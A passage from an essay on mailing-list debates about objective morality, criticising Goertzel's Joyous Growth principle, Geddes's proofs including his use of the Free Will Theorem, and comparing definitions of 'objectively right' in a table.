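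No direct reply to Ames is known, but Goertzel, whose definition of intelligence Ames had borrowed, later discussed a similar idea. In *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, Goertzel (2004) credited another SL4 member, Jef Albright, with proposing "growth" as a basic ethical principle, in a broad sense that included the expansion of complexity. Goertzel combined growth with positive experience in his Principle of Joyous Growth. He thought positive experience alone would be a poor principle, because the ideal universe might then be one endless, mindless orgasm.

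Goertzel's principle handles the composer's case better, because her pain now counts. But the doctor still can't use it to work out how much music is worth how much pain. Goertzel accepted that many different ethical systems fit the principle, and he offered rules of thumb for choosing between them. He also accepted that some people would prefer a "Principle of Human Stability", which would keep human life as close as possible to what it is now. He thought his rules of thumb were meaningful only to people who already accepted Joyous Growth, so he couldn't use them to show someone who prefers stability that she is mistaken.

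### Geddes's proofs

Geddes tried to prove objective morality in his farewell message of August 2005. In his first proof, he asked what allows a mind to think about its own wishes, and answered that laws must determine how thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain. He argued that these laws must be the same for all sentient beings and are therefore objective. He added that thinking must matter more than wishing, because nobody could act on a wish without thinking. He concluded that the true foundation of value is "self actualization", or understanding one's own nature and acting on it, and that this "proves objective morality".

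If there are such laws, they explain how a nurse comes to value her patients' comfort and, equally well, how Street's Caligula comes to value his victims' pain. They are facts about valuing, and they hold whatever anyone thinks of them, but they don't show that either the comfort or the pain is valuable. Similarly, the laws of acoustics apply to every spoken sentence, true or false, so a listener can't use them to decide which sentences to believe.

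Geddes's claim that thinking matters more than wishing has a separate fault: needing one thing in order to use another doesn't make the first more important. A lamp, for example, isn't more important than a letter just because you need it to read the letter in the dark.

The proof from ordered rules fails in the same way, since Caligula's choices follow ordered rules too.

The proof from elegance is more interesting because its first steps are sound. It relies on fellow list member Wei Dai's definition of intelligence as the ability to solve problems with limited computing resources. A mind with limited resources can't try every option. If a problem takes six steps with ten options at each, there are a million possible lines of argument. A rule of thumb that keeps the two most promising options at each step leaves only 64. Geddes was right that harder problems make such rules more important,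 and that using them means judging some options to be better than others.

But "better" here means more likely to solve the problem. A burglar opening a safe also needs good rules of thumb, and he needs better ones if the safe is harder to open. However skilled he becomes, his judgments about which numbers to try won't turn into judgments about whether to steal, although Geddes called both kinds "value judgments".

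*Morality Isn't Logical* points out that mathematicians can reliably check whether an argument is a proof, and once it passes, they don't have to worry that somebody will prove the opposite. Moral arguments have no such check, and people often reuse them to support the opposite conclusion. Anyone could do this with Geddes's argument. The laws of thought that make kindness possible also make cruelty possible, so if they prove that there is an objective morality in favour of kindness, they also prove that there is one in favour of cruelty.

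### Particles with free will

Geddes's fourth proof used the Free Will Theorem, which the Princeton mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen proved in 2004. It holds that if experimenters have some free will, then elementary particles have some too. Geddes quoted the theorem correctly.

The theorem concerns a particle whose spin a physicist can measure along three perpendicular directions. The squared results are always two 1s and a 0, in some order. Kochen and Ernst Specker had shown in the 1960s that the particle's past can't have fixed a single result for every direction, because for certain sets of directions any such list breaks this rule for at least one perpendicular trio. The past could still fix the results if they depended on which trio the physicist picked. Conway and Kochen ruled this out by adding a second particle, too far away for a signal to arrive in time, that always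 gives the same result as the first when measured in the same direction. So if the past doesn't fix the physicists' choices, it doesn't fix the particles' results either.

In *The relativity of originality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the theorem assumes, among other things, that experimenters can set their detectors any way they want. Geddes dropped this condition. He first said that if volition makes sense for humans, it makes sense for particles, and a few lines later he wrote that Conway had mathematically proved that particles have free will.

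He also changed the meaning of "free will". *Conway's Proof Of The Free Will Theorem* reproduces the web page that Geddes quoted. According to the sentence after his quotation, a particle is "free" if its behaviour is not a function of its prior history. This definition does not involve wanting, choosing or preferring one result to another.

Like Geddes, a listener at one of Conway's lectures on the theorem was puzzled by its name, and asked whether Conway was "confusing randomness and free will". According to *I will choose free will* (2009), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, Conway replied passionately that he had proved something precise, which was that if experimenters have a certain property, particles have it too. But he also encouraged grander readings of the theorem. In *Thank Einstein Almighty, They are Free at Last*, an article by the journalist Siobhan Roberts, he marvelled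 that anyone could prove anything exact about a concept as "nebulous" as free will.

Geddes reasoned that particles have free will, that they therefore have volition, and that they can therefore be thought of as moral agents. But an event that the past doesn't determine may be random, and randomness doesn't make anyone responsible. In an April 2005 message that Hal Ruhl quoted on the Everything list, another discussion list, Stathis Papaioannou had written that it didn't seem fair to hold him accountable for his decisions if they came from brain processes that were either completely random or completely determined.

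Even if electrons were moral agents, that wouldn't show that an objective morality exists. Everyone on the lists agreed that humans can make moral decisions, but they still disagreed about whether objective facts make some of those decisions right.

The fifth proof combined the other four. Geddes argued that since brains consist of particles and particles are moral agents, objective moral laws must be part of how every brain works. But a whole needn't share the properties of its parts. For example, a piano is visible even though each of its atoms is too small to see.

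No direct reply to this message is known either. The closest is Yudkowsky's brief criticism of Geddes in his 2008 essay on universally compelling arguments. Geddes (2008) continued the dispute in *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, in which Yudkowsky wakes from cryonic suspension in 2100 and loses an argument with a superintelligence.

### The candidates compared

The table compares Ames's definition with the other main candidates. It omits Geddes's proofs because he tried to prove that objective morality exists but did not define it. The row on superintelligences uses the constitutive reading, under which their choices make acts right.

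| Definition of "objectively right" | No moral words | Separates cases | Independent of opinion | One ranking | Bears on what to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabulich: what everyone should do, whoever asks | No | Codes, but not acts | Not always | No | Yes, through "should" |
| What superintelligences would choose | Yes | Yes | Of human opinion only | Only if they agree | No |
| Yudkowsky in 2002: what his reasoning favours, whatever he may feel later | Yes | Yes | Of his later opinions only | One for each judge | For people who share his premises |
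| Ames: what raises complexity most | Yes | Yes, once repaired | Yes | Not until he weights the four parts | No |
| A natural property, such as meeting human needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | For people who care about those needs |
| A primitive concept | No | In agreed cases | Yes, if it refers to anything | Yes, but nobody can show which | Yes, if it refers to anything |

None of the proposed definitions passes every test outright. The four that avoid moral words and distinguish between cases either give no guidance on what to do or guide only some people. Fabulich's definition and the primitive concept are meant to guide everyone, but they rely on a moral concept that they don't explain.

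This pattern arises because people use "should" to mark an answer as one that is supposed to guide them. If you replace the word with a description of complexity or of a machine's choices, the guidance has to come from somewhere else, most obviously from what people already care about.

The natural-property account does best, because most people care a great deal about human needs. A version of it appeared on the Extropians list in October 1997, when a member posting as The Low Golden Willow defended a message by Greg Burch that used "objective" in this modest way. The argument was that most people want to live, and to live in societies that work well, so as a matter of observation most people should follow certain rules. Here "should" means only that following the rules helps people get what they want, as in advice about which train to take. The argument doesn't apply to someone who would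 like society to collapse, and it claims only to cover most people.

A naturalist can reply that nobody should ask for more than this. A person who doesn't care who lives or dies has no reason to care that something is poisonous, but nobody thinks the word "poisonous" is defective. Finlay's example of a rational villain, who knows that his crimes are wrong and doesn't care, suggests that people use "wrong" the same way. If so, the natural-property account needs only a rule for weighing one need against another. Someone who thinks the villain has a reason to stop, even though he doesn't care, will find the account too weak.

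A definition can guide people without using moral words. "What you would choose if you knew more" contains no moral word, but it guides Fred, who wants the diamond and is about to open the wrong box, because it starts from his own wishes. Someone who wants the box left shut may get a different answer, so the definition gives everybody the same ranking only if their better-informed wishes agree. If everyone, when fully informed, cared about the same natural property above all others, a definition based on that property could pass all five tests, at least for the people who exist.

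### Empty phrases and changes of subject

The superintelligence definition and Ames's scale both yield definite claims, and people could in principle discover whether those claims are true. The definitions fail because someone can accept the verdict and still ask the original question. The doctor may agree that leaving the composer in pain would add complexity and still wonder whether it would be right. She hasn't misunderstood Ames, who has answered a question about complexity rather than the one she was asking.

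A definition that depends on opinion changes the subject in a similar way. "Most people disapprove of this" has a clear meaning, and a pollster can check it, but it doesn't answer whether most people are mistaken.

Fabulich's definition and Goertzel's principle are meaningful but incomplete. Fabulich said clearly what makes a code objective but not what makes it correct. Goertzel said what to promote but left open how to trade one part of it against another. Similarly, "meet me at a café near the station" is meaningful even if there are nine cafés and it doesn't specify which one.

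Failing to separate cases is a much worse fault, and a formula in *More musings*, which Geddes (2004) sent to SL4, shows why: "Universal Morality x Personal Morality = Mind". Geddes held that every mind already contains the whole of universal morality, but that people see it only dimly, like a blurred hologram, because their personal morality obscures it. He wrote that there is only one universal morality and that personal morality "has many degrees of freedom".

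If the multiplication sign is taken literally, and Ann's mind is 12 and Bob's is 20, universal morality could be 4, with personal moralities of 3 and 5. It could also be 2, with personal moralities of 6 and 10, or any other number except zero. Nobody can observe universal morality directly, and whatever Ann and Bob are like, some choice of personal moralities will make the formula true. Physicists also multiply quantities when they say force is mass times acceleration, but they can measure all three separately. Geddes gave no way to measure either of his factors, so his formula fits a universal morality of kindness and one of cruelty equally well.

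Geddes meant the multiplication only as an analogy, but without it his definition leaves even less to test. "Universal morality", as he stated it, has no more meaning than "blick".

The primitive concept is harder to judge, because its defenders can point to clear cases. The early encyclopedia text in *Wikipedia 10K Redux* introduces the idea by contrasting hardness, roundness and dampness, which people can perceive, with the goodness of *Moby-Dick* and the rightness of paying one's debts. Two people who disagree about whether a towel is damp can both touch it. But if they agree on every fact about a debt and still disagree about whether the debtor should pay, each can appeal only to how the case seems to them. One of them may be misapplying a concept they share, or each may have a different standard in mind, or only a feeling, and we can't tell which from the clear cases on which they agree.
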